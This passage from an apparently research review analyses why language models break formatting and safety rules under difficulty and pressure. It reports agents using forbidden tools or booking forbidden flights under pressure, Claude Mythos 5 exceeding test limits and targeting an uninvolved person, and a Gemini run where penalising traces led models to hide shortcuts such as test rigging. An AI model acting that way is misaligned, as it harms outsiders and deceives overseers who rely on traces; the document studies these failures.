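| Fine-tuning | 7.86% | 23.10% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7.62% | 32.82% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.48% | 28.39% |
| Reinforcement learning only, with a format reward | 14.52% | 24.80% |

Compliance halved while accuracy more than doubled. Fine-tuning caused nearly all of the fall in compliance, and the reinforcement learning that followed reduced compliance on only one more of the 420 items. Outcome rewards are therefore not the main cause here, although they did lower compliance when the experimenters used them alone. QwQ-32B itself follows all the rules on 40% of MathIF items, so its student learned its way of reasoning but not its compliance, probably because the examples showed QwQ-32B solving problems without such rules.

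The format reward gave an attempt an extra 0.1 if its reasoning was between the right markers. This was unrelated to the rules in MathIF, but compliance was 4 points higher with the reward than without it, and accuracy was 3.6 points lower. Even a small reward for form might help a model follow other rules about form, but the format reward did not help the two models already specialised in mathematics.

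The other three models are weak evidence either way, because they started at 10% or below and none of them lost more than nine items under any kind of training. The rules also concern the response, and the paper does not break these results down by difficulty, so the results show that training on mathematics can lower compliance in general, but not that it lowers compliance most on hard problems.

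The experimenters also varied how much a model could write during training. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B further with reinforcement learning and capped the length of each attempt. Any attempt that exceeded the cap received no reward for its answer.

| Cap during training | Strict compliance | Soft compliance | Average accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.14% | 36.62% | 36.13% |
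| 1,000 tokens | 19.05% | 39.88% | 28.73% |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.43% | 36.75% | 36.32% |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.91% | 35.87% | 40.03% |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.29% | 34.13% | 39.82% |

With the tightest cap, compliance rose above its starting level even though the reward depended only on the answer, so outcome rewards need not lower compliance. The effect seems to depend on which style of reasoning gets rewarded, and a loose cap lets long traces succeed. Raising the cap from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens reduced strict compliance by 11 items without improving accuracy, so lower compliance did not always come with better mathematics. But the differences are small for a test of 420 items, and the fall in strict compliance is not perfectly steady.

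Outcome rewards can also weaken the connection between the trace and the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of reasoning task. They measured how much the answer depended on the trace by cutting the trace short at successive points and checking whether the model already favoured its final answer. They also assessed whether a reader could check the trace by testing whether another model reached the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and the question together.

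The first property declined on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second on 17. On many tasks where both ended up low, the model improved about as much when trained to answer without any reasoning. When Yu and colleagues added rewards for the two properties, both improved and the model remained as accurate as before. The experiment shows that a quality of the reasoning can decline when nothing rewards it, and that a direct reward can raise it without making the answers worse, although neither property is a process rule.

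### Rewarding or demonstrating compliance

Reinforcement learning can also raise compliance if the reward includes it. *ImpRIF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models on instructions whose conditions the model has to work out, such as by calculating which rule applies. For a single-turn prompt, the main part of the reward was the share of rules that the answer satisfied, as in MathIF's soft compliance. Another part scored the logic and correctness of the trace. On the paper's own test, fine-tuning followed by GRPO raised the share of rules that Qwen3-32B followed from 59.11% to 80.81%, and GRPO alone raised it to 75.44%. The model also improved on five tests from other researchers. This shows that reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably make models worse at following rules, but these rules were about responses, so the result doesn't show that a model would follow rules about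 its trace.

Kwon and colleagues trained directly on process rules by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on reasoning traces that followed them. They took the model's own traces on questions unlike those in ReasonIF and rewrote each trace to fit a rule. A program handled the rules on capitals, commas, JSON and the closing disclaimer, while GPT-4o handled the language rule and shortened traces that had a word limit. About 95% of the rewritten traces followed their rule.

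After training on 238 examples, the model's trace compliance rose from 11% to 27%. Its compliance rose from 0% to 35% when told to use capitals and from 0% to 9% when told to use JSON, but it became worse at keeping word limits. Accuracy fell from 77% to 73%, a difference of only 12 of the 300 questions. After training on another 715 examples, trace compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%.

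Kwon and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to overfitting, meaning that the model adapted too closely to training examples that had little in common with the test. But they measured accuracy only while the model was asked to follow rules. A model that follows more rules may solve fewer problems because the rules interfere with its reasoning or compete with the problem for a limited resource. To distinguish the effect of overfitting from the effect of following rules, they would also have to test the trained model without any rules.

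### Correcting a few tokens at a time

In the training method that Yakovleva and colleagues propose, an editor, which may be a simple program or another language model, finds the first place where a trace breaks its rule and replaces as little text as possible. The model then continues from the corrected text, and the editor looks for the next violation. The editor repeats this process up to ten times, then discards any trace that still breaks the rule.

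For example, a prompt might ask the model to reason in Chinese and answer in English. If the model starts reasoning in English, the editor replaces the opening with Chinese, and may have to correct it again before the model continues in Chinese. The model may then stay in Chinese for the answer, so the editor rewrites the start of the answer in English.

Training concentrates on the corrections, which average fewer than two tokens each. If $s$ is the text up to a violation, $y^*$ is the correction and $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to it, training tries to minimise

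$$\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(y^* \mid s)\right]$$

A correction that the model gave a 1% probability adds 4.6 to the loss, and one that it gave 90% adds about 0.1. A second term discourages changes to how the model continues after each correction. In the offline version, the editor corrects a fixed set of traces before training starts. In the online version, the editor keeps correcting new traces as the model improves, so the corrections address the mistakes the model still makes.

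Yakovleva and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on the six kinds of rule in ReasonIF, using different questions from the same five sources as the test. They compared both versions with three other kinds of training. In one, the model imitated each whole edited trace. In another, it imitated complete responses from GPT-5. The third used GRPO with a reward for following the rule. They also tested three rules that were not used in training: mark a draft answer with tags, divide the reasoning into four labelled parts, and compare two approaches before choosing one. Finally, they tested the models without any rules on 400 olympiad-level problems.

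| Training | Compliance with the six trained rules | Compliance with unseen rules | Olympiad accuracy, no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| Imitating whole edited traces | 40% | 5% | 61% |
| Imitating GPT-5 | 92% | 63% | 43% |
| GRPO with a reward for compliance | 64% | 30% | 60% |
| Edits, offline | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| Edits, online | 97% | 34% | 59% |

Online editing raised Qwen3's compliance from 13% to 97% and barely changed its accuracy on olympiad problems. Training it to imitate GPT-5 raised compliance nearly as much but lowered accuracy by 18 points, perhaps because GPT-5's way of reasoning did not suit Qwen3. Online editing also raised compliance on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, from 8% to 96%.

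The difference between 40% and 87% is the clearest evidence about credit assignment, because both figures come from training on the same edited traces. The figure was 40% when the model learned from every token, most of which it had written itself, and 87% when it learned mainly from the corrections. A trace has at most ten corrections, which may make up only about 20 tokens out of thousands, so what they teach about the rule is easily lost when the model learns from every token.

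GRPO's results fit the earlier calculation. It never taught either model to use JSON, although the reward depended on compliance. If no attempt in a group follows the rule, every attempt gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from that group. If a model uses JSON once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain an example to reward. For rules that Qwen3-32B already followed some of the time, GRPO raised compliance from 44% to 100% for the language rule and from 26% to 97% for the ban on commas. The untrained model essentially never used capitals, and results for that rule varied widely between three training runs. A missing reward can therefore explain why a model never learned a rule, but adding the reward may not be enough to teach it.

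GRPO with a reward for compliance but none for correct answers lowered accuracy on ReasonIF's own questions, tested without the rules, from 96% to 91%. Accuracy on the olympiad problems was almost unchanged.

The results with unseen rules suggest that a model can learn a more general skill than following the six trained rules. Offline editing raised compliance with unseen rules from 2% to 68%, perhaps because the model had learned that instructions about reasoning apply to its trace. Online editing reached only 34%. Yakovleva and colleagues think that its later corrections concentrated on the remaining mistakes with the trained rules, whereas offline editing corrected the untrained model's wider range of mistakes. The general skill also seems fragile, because without the term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, offline editing still reached 85% on the trained rules but only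 30% on the unseen ones.

### Compliance on the hardest questions

Yakovleva and colleagues give compliance by rule but not by source, so they don't show directly whether it still falls with difficulty. The overall figure nevertheless limits how far it can have fallen. ReasonIF has 300 items, 61 of them from AIME. Compliance of 97% leaves 9 failures, and even if all of them were on AIME, compliance there would be

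$$\frac{61 - 9}{61} \approx 85\%$$

Before training, the model followed its rule on only 13% of all items. Training could not have raised compliance this far if a fixed limit kept the model from following these rules while solving competition problems. The training took about ten hours and adjusted a relatively small set of added weights, so the model probably already had most of the ability that the rules require. The training-signal account predicts these large gains on both easy and hard problems.

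The capacity account could still hold in a less rigid form. Practice can make a task less demanding, as it did for the people Schumacher and colleagues trained to respond to tones and circles together. Training might likewise let a model follow a rule using less of its limited capacity. Testing this would require measuring accuracy when the rule applies, but the 61% and 59% figures come from tests with no rule. They show that training did not damage the model's mathematics, but they don't measure whether reasoning in capitals does.

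The AIME problems were also not very hard for this model. With no rule to follow, the untrained Qwen3-32B answered 96% of all the ReasonIF questions correctly, so it must have solved at least about 80% of the AIME questions. The olympiad problems were harder for it, but nobody tested compliance on them. Compliance might still fall on problems that the trained model usually gets wrong.

Word limits should be considered separately from other constraints because a model can meet them by ending its reasoning early. When a trace exceeded its limit in training, the editor cut the reasoning off and made the model answer. Compliance with word limits rose from 0% to 99%, but on hard problems the limit may well have kept the model from reaching the correct answer.

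### Why developers may leave the trace unrewarded

Even if a few corrections can teach a model to keep process rules, earlier models may have complied poorly partly because developers have a reason not to train on traces. A trace can show that a model is taking a forbidden shortcut, such as rigging a test instead of solving the task, and penalising the model for this may teach it to stop mentioning the shortcut.

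Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in that reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

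If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46. Someone who relied on the traces would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

In a comparable run where the scoring had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It is unclear from the quoted passage whether shortcuts also became more common in that run, so the penalty may not have caused the 26% rise. The run was also small and, according to Google, "not part of any production model". Dragan and Popa present it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

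Rewarding a model for reasoning in capitals is much less risky than penalizing it for mentioning shortcuts, because the model can admit to a shortcut in capitals as easily as in lower case. Rules about content are harder to train without also teaching concealment. For example, a model rewarded for stating that it has checked each assumption might learn to write the statement without checking.

Even training on harmless rules could make traces less useful for monitoring, if it gives a model a general ability to control what it writes in them. Yakovleva and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their method to suppress reasoning that matters for safety, though that person would have to write a rule and corrections that others could inspect. Some models already have considerable control over their traces. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than all current models on CoTControl,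 a benchmark for this ability, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark did not yet exist.

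## Safety rules under pressure

Developers may not reward the reasoning trace, but they do train models to avoid harmful acts. Users also add their own safety rules, such as "never use this tool" or "ask before deleting", when a model works as an agent, using tools to carry out a task in many steps. The capacity, priority and training-signal accounts all suggest ways such rules might fail. But safety rules differ from rules about capitals and commas, and some of the differences should make them more likely to hold.

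### How safety rules differ from formatting rules

Safety rules mostly govern actions. An agent that tidies a company's files might write 20,000 words of reasoning but make only ten deletions. If it has a 99.9% chance of following a rule each time the rule applies, it will almost certainly break a rule about capital letters that applies to every word. But if it must ask before deleting anything, it has a 99% chance of asking all ten times. A deletion is also a distinct event, which can prompt the agent to follow the rule, much as a prominent cue helps people remember what they intended to do.

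Developers also train many safety rules directly, by rewarding a model for refusing harmful requests. If the training-signal account is right, models should follow these rules better on hard tasks than they follow an unrewarded rule about the trace. This protection may be narrow, though, because training can cover broad kinds of harm but not every rule a user might write. A model may have had as little training on a ban on one company's billing tool as on a ban on commas.

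Many safety rules are prohibitions, which an agent can follow by doing nothing. Following one should take little capacity, and bans on particular words did survive Mittal's added tasks. "Ask before deleting" takes more capacity because the agent has to notice that it is about to delete something, stop, ask, and wait for an answer. That makes the rule more like an intention in prospective memory than a ban.

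Safety rules are more fragile than formatting rules because they often forbid the quickest way to finish a task, and sometimes the only way. A rule to write in capitals makes a geometry problem slightly more awkward.

### A blocked path is not a harder problem

Suppose a database will stop working in ten minutes unless an agent frees some disk space. The disk is full of old backups, but the agent must ask their owner before deleting them, and the owner isn't answering. The agent is under operational pressure, but the problem isn't difficult, because the agent knows a single command that would free the space. In a difficult version without pressure, the agent would have all week and an owner who replies at once, but it would have to work out which of thousands of files it could safely remove.

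On the priority account, an agent drops a rule if following it would lower the chance of finishing the task too much, given what the rule and the task are worth. If the owner can't be reached, following the rule lowers that chance from nearly 1 to 0. Leaving effort aside, the agent will then follow the rule only if it is worth more than the task. An urgent message from a manager makes finishing more valuable, so the agent becomes less likely to follow the rule.

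Difficulty can have the same effect if a shortcut avoids the hard part of the task. Suppose editing a test always makes a program appear to work, while honest programming works with probability $p$. Refusing to edit the test then lowers the chance of apparent success by $1 - p$, which is 5 percentage points on a problem the agent solves 95% of the time and 80 points on one it solves 20% of the time. A safety rule could therefore fail more often on harder problems even if the agent has spare capacity. To test the capacity account, an experimenter needs hard tasks in which breaking the rule brings no advantage.

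### An approved tool that keeps failing

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) studied pressure without making the work much harder. It gave 12 models simulated jobs in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and "self-proliferation", which covers acts such as an AI copying itself or acquiring resources. In each scenario, two tools could supposedly complete the task. The instructions forbade one and described the harm it would do. The approved tool always returned an error message that attributed the failure to the system behind the tool rather than to how the model had called it.

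At first the model received only the task and had up to 12 turns to work on it. It then received up to 12 messages, each more pressing than the last, with up to 12 more turns after each. The early messages came from automated systems and the later ones from senior executives or board members. Each run used one of six kinds of pressure: deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources, threats to the model's own future, offers of power, or signs that nobody was checking. The run ended when the model used the forbidden tool or when the messages ran out. With 979 scenarios and six kinds of pressure, the benchmark has 5,874 tasks.

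The table gives the share of scenarios in which a model used the forbidden tool, first with no pressure messages and then at any point up to the highest pressure. It also gives the average pressure level, from 0 to 12, at which models used the tool.

| Model | No pressure | Up to the highest pressure | Average level at first misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 1.8 |
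| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 5.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 1.1 |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 2.5 |

The rate rose for every model, but pressure may not be the only reason. The second column counts a single use of the forbidden tool anywhere in a run of up to 156 turns, so models had far more opportunities than in the first. If a model had the same chance $h$ of misusing the tool at each of the 13 levels, whatever the messages said, the share of scenarios with at least one misuse would be

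$$1 - (1-h)^{13}$$

For GPT-4o, $h$ = 0.047 gives 46.5%, almost exactly the observed rate, so longer runs could account for the whole increase. For o3, the formula gives 25%, well above the observed 10.5%. Scenarios probably differ in how likely they are to lead a model to break the rules, so a model that follows them at the start of a scenario will tend to keep following them.

Gemini 2.0 Flash is different because the formula gives 39%, half the observed rate, and the model's misuse came soon after the messages began. Something changed at that point, but the messages coincided with more failures of the approved tool. A control group given neutral messages and the same number of errors would show how much the pressure contributed.

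Sehwag and colleagues also found that some models often used the forbidden tool immediately after a pressure message. For GPT-4o and Qwen 3 8B, over 90% of misuses came at that point. The test's design partly explains this pattern for GPT-4o. The model gave up on the task at about half of the pressure levels, and each time the test immediately sent the next pressure message, so the model's next action always followed one. Even so, GPT-4o sometimes went from declining to continue to using the forbidden tool once the message arrived.

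Giving up never ended a PropensityBench run, so a model that refused had to keep refusing. In *ImpossibleBench*, some models cheated much less when they could flag a faulty task and stop. The PropensityBench rates therefore describe agents whose supervisors do not accept a refusal. The forbidden tool was also easier to use because it needed no inputs, whereas a model had to gather information before it could call the approved one.

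When the experimenters asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models said no in over 99% of cases. They could state the rule they went on to break, as people with goal neglect can. They may have lacked a cue. When the experimenters gave the tool a harmless-sounding name, average misuse up to the highest pressure rose from 46.9% to 64.2%, and o4-mini's rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. The instructions still identified the tool and described its consequences, so the models had the same information without the reminder in the name.

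The 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. More capable models were not noticeably safer, since the correlation between misuse and a popular measure of general ability was only about 0.1.

### Deadlines, faulty tools and insistent users

In PropensityBench, the pressure came mostly from messages written in advance. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, focus more on pressure that builds up as an agent works and its permitted options run out. They describe three sources of this pressure: resources such as time or money may be too scarce to do the task properly; the environment may get in the way, such as when tools fail; and users may plead, threaten or stress the consequences of failure.

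The first tests used TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans trips within limits such as a budget. One version extended the work to more than 50 steps without feedback, and in another the tools sometimes failed or returned incomplete results. Both changes lowered compliance, although nobody had told the agents to hurry. Compliance fell more for the user's explicit requirements than for commonsense ones, such as not visiting two cities at once. These results fit the capacity account, since the agents had more to deal with while the rules stayed the same. But the longer task also gave them more chances to break a rule.

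The main experiment used 1,000 tasks. They came from TravelPlanner, from WebArena (tasks on realistic websites), from ToolBench (requests that require a wide range of online services), and from a set of 50 medical consultations. Jiang and Tang added strict rules that conflicted with what the user wanted, and compared low and high pressure. They scored rule-keeping as the average share of applicable rules that an agent satisfied at each step:

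$$\text{SAR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{1}{K_t}\sum_{k=1}^{K_t} c_{t,k}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $K_t$ is the number of rules that apply at step $t$, and $c_{t,k}$ is 1 if the agent satisfies rule $k$ at that step and 0 otherwise. A task counted as a success if the agent achieved the user's goal, even by breaking a rule. If no permitted solution existed, a well-explained refusal also counted.

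| Model | Rules kept, low pressure | Rules kept, high pressure | Success, low pressure | Success, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |

Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents strategically give up safety to complete the task. GPT-4o fits that description, because its success rate rose by 8 points while it kept fewer rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro fits it much less well, because it had the largest fall in rule-keeping and also succeeded less often. If it was giving up safety to complete more tasks, that didn't work. The two Qwen models also got worse on both measures. High pressure may have made their tasks harder as well as more urgent.

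The compliance score is not ideal for safety rules because it averages over steps. An agent with one rule and 20 steps could book a single forbidden flight and still score 95%. For a ban on deleting files, a single breach matters more than the average. The rules in the travel tasks also vary greatly in importance. One concerns the type of food, while another requires the user to confirm any costly or risky action, which is close to "ask before deleting". A fall in the average could come from breaking either rule.

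One pair of examples separates pressure from difficulty. An agent had to get a user to Tokyo by 09:00 without air travel, but the fastest train would arrive five hours late. When the user stressed the urgency, the agent decided to book a flight as an exception. Without the urgent language, an agent facing the same blocked route refused and explained why. The two problems were equally hard, so capacity alone would not explain the difference. The pair was chosen for illustration, so it cannot show how often this happens.

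Jiang and Tang also had GPT-4o rate each agent's reasoning from 0 to 5. A score of 0 meant a firm refusal, 2 meant the agent broke a rule through forgetting or confusion, and 5 meant it argued for breaking the rule. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human raters on 92.3% of a sample of 300. The average score was 1.6 for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.6 for GPT-4o. Jiang and Tang infer that small models forget the rules and large ones justify breaking them. If so, the capacity account fits small models and the priority account fits large ones.

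The larger models' scores support that inference better than Qwen3-8B's score does. Its average of 1.6 could come from an agent that usually forgets the rule, but also from one that refuses in 60% of cases and makes a fairly weak excuse (a score of 4) in the other 40%. An agent may also decide to break a rule first and argue for it afterward, so the argument may not have caused the decision.

Under high pressure, stating the rules prominently and repeatedly raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 32.8% to 40.9%, but GPT-4o's fell slightly, from 54.5% to 51.1%. This is another hint about how the models differ, because a model that has lost track of a rule should benefit from seeing it again, but one that is overriding it may not.

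### Calling an act harmful and doing it anyway

A much newer model also showed a gap between stating a rule and following it. In July 2026, UK AISI tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The test had internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs and affected people and organisations outside the test. In the most serious case, it targeted a person who had nothing to do with the test, though UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

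Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated that case in a simulation. They took the model's summary of its earlier work, added evidence that the person was real and uninvolved, and either let the model continue or asked it directly about the situation. With about four pieces of evidence added, more than half of Mythos 5's answers to the direct question described going ahead as harmful and outside the test's limits. When allowed to continue, it went ahead every time, even with 16 pieces added. Six of the seven models compared often took actions that they called harmful when asked separately. When the question was simply whether the person was real, only three showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

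A direct question may prompt a judgement that the model would not have made while working. When models went ahead, they explicitly considered real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. In the other runs, the rule against harming outsiders may have played no part in the decision. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they did not test this. When they also added an explicit ban to the summary, Mythos 5 went ahead in three of 25 runs. That is a large improvement, though with so few runs the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

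### Hospital shifts and the drift towards accidents

People at work also break safety rules that they know well. Hospital staff are supposed to clean their hands when they enter and leave a patient's room. In *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*, Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015) analysed 13.7 million hand-cleaning opportunities among 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals. According to Infection Control Today, soap and sanitiser dispensers read the caregivers' badges, so the researchers did not have to rely on self-reports.

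Compliance with hand-hygiene rules fell from about 43% in the first hour of a 12-hour shift to 35% in the last, according to AHRQ PSNet's *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015), a summary from a US government health agency. After statistical adjustment, Dai and colleagues put the fall at 8.7 percentage points, and it was larger when the work was more intense. Compliance was higher after a longer break between shifts, especially for people who had ended their previous shift with low compliance. The researchers extrapolated that the fall could cause 600,000 extra infections and up to 35,000 deaths a year in the United States, an estimate that goes well beyond what they measured.

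Dai and colleagues expected the fall in hand washing because of theories of fatigue and depletion, which resemble the capacity account. Laboratory support for ego depletion is weak, but a 12-hour shift is far longer and harder than a laboratory task such as crossing out letters for a few minutes. Priorities could also explain why intense work made the fall larger, since stopping to wash takes time from other patients. Priorities less easily explain why longer breaks helped, because a caregiver's workload on the next shift need not depend on how long they rested. However, nobody assigned the breaks at random, so shifts that follow long breaks may differ in other ways.

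Caregivers missed 57 of every 100 occasions in the first hour of a shift and 65 in the last, so about seven in eight of the last hour's misses would have occurred even at the first hour's rate. The models in ReasonIF likewise broke most rules about their reasoning traces even on easy problems.

The comparison with fatigue is limited because a language model does not tire. Its weights are the same on the thousandth step as on the first, and only the text in its context has changed. A new conversation therefore restores its starting condition completely, which even a long break may not do for a nurse.

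Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, gave a different explanation of how safe practice erodes in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He described work as having three limits, beyond which the organisation fails economically, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work becomes unsafe. Managers push people away from economic failure, and people look for ways to reduce their effort. Both pressures tend to move work towards the safety limit, as people try small variations and keep those that save time or money.

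People may cross that limit without noticing, because one unsafe act seldom causes an accident when other safeguards are in place. Suppose skipping a check causes an accident once in 10,000 times. Someone who skips it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing go wrong, and saves time with each skip. Several people in different parts of an organisation may do this, each relying on safeguards the others have weakened.

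Rasmussen's account fits the priority account better than the capacity account, because safety can erode without anyone being overloaded. It differs from PropensityBench, where the models carried nothing over from one run to the next. Training is closer to the drift he describes. If an agent is rewarded for finishing and not penalised for skipping a check, each update makes the shortcut a little more likely, just as outcome rewards can favour breaking a rule about capitals.

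### What the accounts predict for safety rules

The table sets out what we should expect if each account were the whole explanation.

| Account | "Never use this tool" | "Ask before deleting" | Easy task with the approved route blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Survives hard tasks, because it takes almost no work to keep | Fails more on hard tasks, because the agent has to notice the moment and stop | Little change |
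| Priority | Fails when the tool is the best way to finish | Fails when waiting threatens the task | Many more violations |
| Training-signal | Survives if training covered similar harms | Fails unless training rewarded stopping to ask | More violations, unless training included such situations |

The capacity account has some support from results with longer travel tasks and faulty tools, and Qwen3-32B also benefited from repeated rules. But it does not explain why urgent language led an agent to book a forbidden flight when the route was blocked with or without that language. It also does not explain why models use a forbidden tool that they can correctly identify, unless the growing history of errors and messages weakened the rule's influence. In PropensityBench that history stayed in the model's context throughout, so interference could have contributed.

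The evidence for the priority account is stronger. The account correctly predicts that violations can rise even when a task gets no harder, and GPT-4o's higher success rate under pressure is what we should expect if it broke rules to finish. In UK AISI's earlier study of simulated environments, both stronger incentives and clearer instructions changed how often models misbehaved. The effect of tool names is harder to explain, because a model that weighed the stated consequences against the value of the task should have made the same choice whatever the tool was called.

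The training-signal account explains the names more easily, since a model might learn to avoid things that sound harmful without learning to act on a description of their effects. It could also explain why o3 misused the forbidden tool so much less than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but we can't check this without knowing how the companies trained them. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that misuse was common in self-proliferation (52.8% on average) because developers have given it little attention in safety training. But misuse was slightly more common in cybersecurity (55.5%), which developers have worried about for years. The researchers attribute the cybersecurity result to the models' extensive training on code, which may make shortcuts easier to find.

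An experiment that varied difficulty and pressure separately would distinguish the accounts better. Some agents would get easy tasks and others hard ones, and the approved tool would fail for half of each group. All agents would have the same number of turns, and the forbidden tool would not make the hard tasks easier. If violations rose with difficulty even when the approved tool worked, that would support the capacity account. If they rose only when it failed, the priority account would be more likely. Training some of the agents on other tasks with failing tools would then show how much of the effect depends on what they had practised.

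### Whether results on formatting rules transfer

A model's record on formatting rules may not predict how it will treat safety rules. In ReasonIF, models followed rules about their traces only 15.6% of the time, whereas models in PropensityBench avoided the forbidden tool in 81% of scenarios before any pressure began. Much of the fall in formatting compliance probably comes from longer text, which matters less for a rule that applies to a few actions. A model also has little reason to value capital letters, so its willingness to drop them is weak evidence of how it would treat a rule against causing harm.

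The formatting experiments also leave out the situation in which safety rules seem most fragile, when following the rule makes the task impossible. In ReasonIF, a model told to reason in capitals can always still solve the problem, if less conveniently. A model could therefore keep to capitals on the hardest olympiad problem and still use a forbidden tool when the approved one fails, or it could break the capitals rule and still avoid the forbidden tool.

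Some rules are both process rules and safety rules. For example, an agent might have to list everything a command will delete before running it. Following such a rule takes effort, requires the agent to remember it at the right moment, and delays the task, so the rule could fail for any of the reasons the three accounts propose.

Researchers could test for transfer directly by running the same models on both kinds of rule. Training by Yakovleva and colleagues brought Qwen3-32B's compliance with process rules to 97%. If the same training made the model use the forbidden tool less often under pressure, the two kinds of rule would have something important in common. Even then, a compliance rate that is good for formatting might be too low for safety, because an agent that asked permission for 97% of 1,000 deletions would still delete 30 things without asking.

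## Ways to keep a rule in force on hard problems

Training can make a model follow process rules far more often, but most people who write the rules cannot retrain the model. They can still repeat the rule, ask the model to check its work, or have a program block forbidden actions, but which of these helps depends on how the rule failed.

### Repeating the rule

If a rule has lost influence during a long trace, restating it should restore some compliance. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* reports an experiment that repeated the rules at the end of the trace. With the repetition, Qwen3-32B followed all the rules on 65 more of the 420 items but solved 26 fewer. The tradeoff was much worse for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which followed all the rules on 19 more items but solved 39 fewer.

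Many users need an output that is both correct and compliant. If correctness and compliance are independent, the reminder raises the share of such outputs from about 31% to 38% for Qwen3-32B, so it is worth having for that model. For the smaller model, it lowers the share from 5.4% to 4.8%.

A reminder at the end of the reasoning trace comes too late for a rule about the trace itself. Mittal's reminder at the end of the prompt comes early enough, but the later parts of a long trace would be far from it. A program would probably have to interrupt the trace and restate the rule at intervals, perhaps whenever the model switches approaches, though each interruption might disturb the reasoning.

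### If-then plans

People can prepare their own reminders by linking an intention to a specific event, as in "If I am about to delete a file, I will ask its owner first." The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls such plans implementation intentions. They address cases where a person encounters the event that calls for a rule but does not think of the rule.

*Improving children's ability to remember intentions* describes how experimenters teach if-then plans. People usually put the instruction into if-then form and say it aloud three times, or picture it for 30 to 45 seconds. According to a meta-analysis that the review cites, both methods improve prospective memory in healthy young adults, and combining them works better than either alone.

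The evidence on whether these plans work during demanding tasks is mixed. *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* describes an experiment in which people tracked a target while responding to certain signals. Both tasks required vision and hand movements, so they should have competed for the same resources. People with an if-then plan responded faster to the critical signals and tracked the target as well as people without one. However, *The Effect of Implementation Intentions on Prospective Memory Commission Errors* states that the link between event and action tends to break down when the main task demands a lot of attention. It also states that a plan can lead people to carry out an intention when they no longer should.

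In the earlier worked example, a person under load followed the rule 58% of the time with a weak cue and 79% with a strong one. An if-then plan could produce that gain by strengthening the cue, but if the plan's if-then link fails under load, the rate returns to 58%. A checklist avoids this problem by presenting the rule at a fixed point in the work, if the person stops to use it. For an AI agent, a program could insert the rule just before each deletion.

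### A second attempt after feedback

A model that breaks a rule without detecting the failure might correct itself once told about it. Kwon and colleagues gave models a second attempt at each ReasonIF item where their reasoning trace had broken the rule. They showed each model its earlier reasoning and said it had not followed the instructions, but did not explain what was wrong. Average compliance rose by 16.6 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 gained the most, 23.7 points, but compliance remained below 45% for every model.

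About 84% of the first traces had failed, so the second attempt repaired only about one failure in five, even though a program had already detected the violations. Some of the gain might also have occurred without feedback. If every trace had the same 15.6% chance of following its rule, a second try after each failure would add

$$0.156 \times (1 - 0.156) \approx 0.132$$

or about 13 points. The real contribution of another try is probably smaller, because no model ever followed the JSON or capitals rules the first time. An experiment with a second attempt but no feedback would settle how much the feedback helped.

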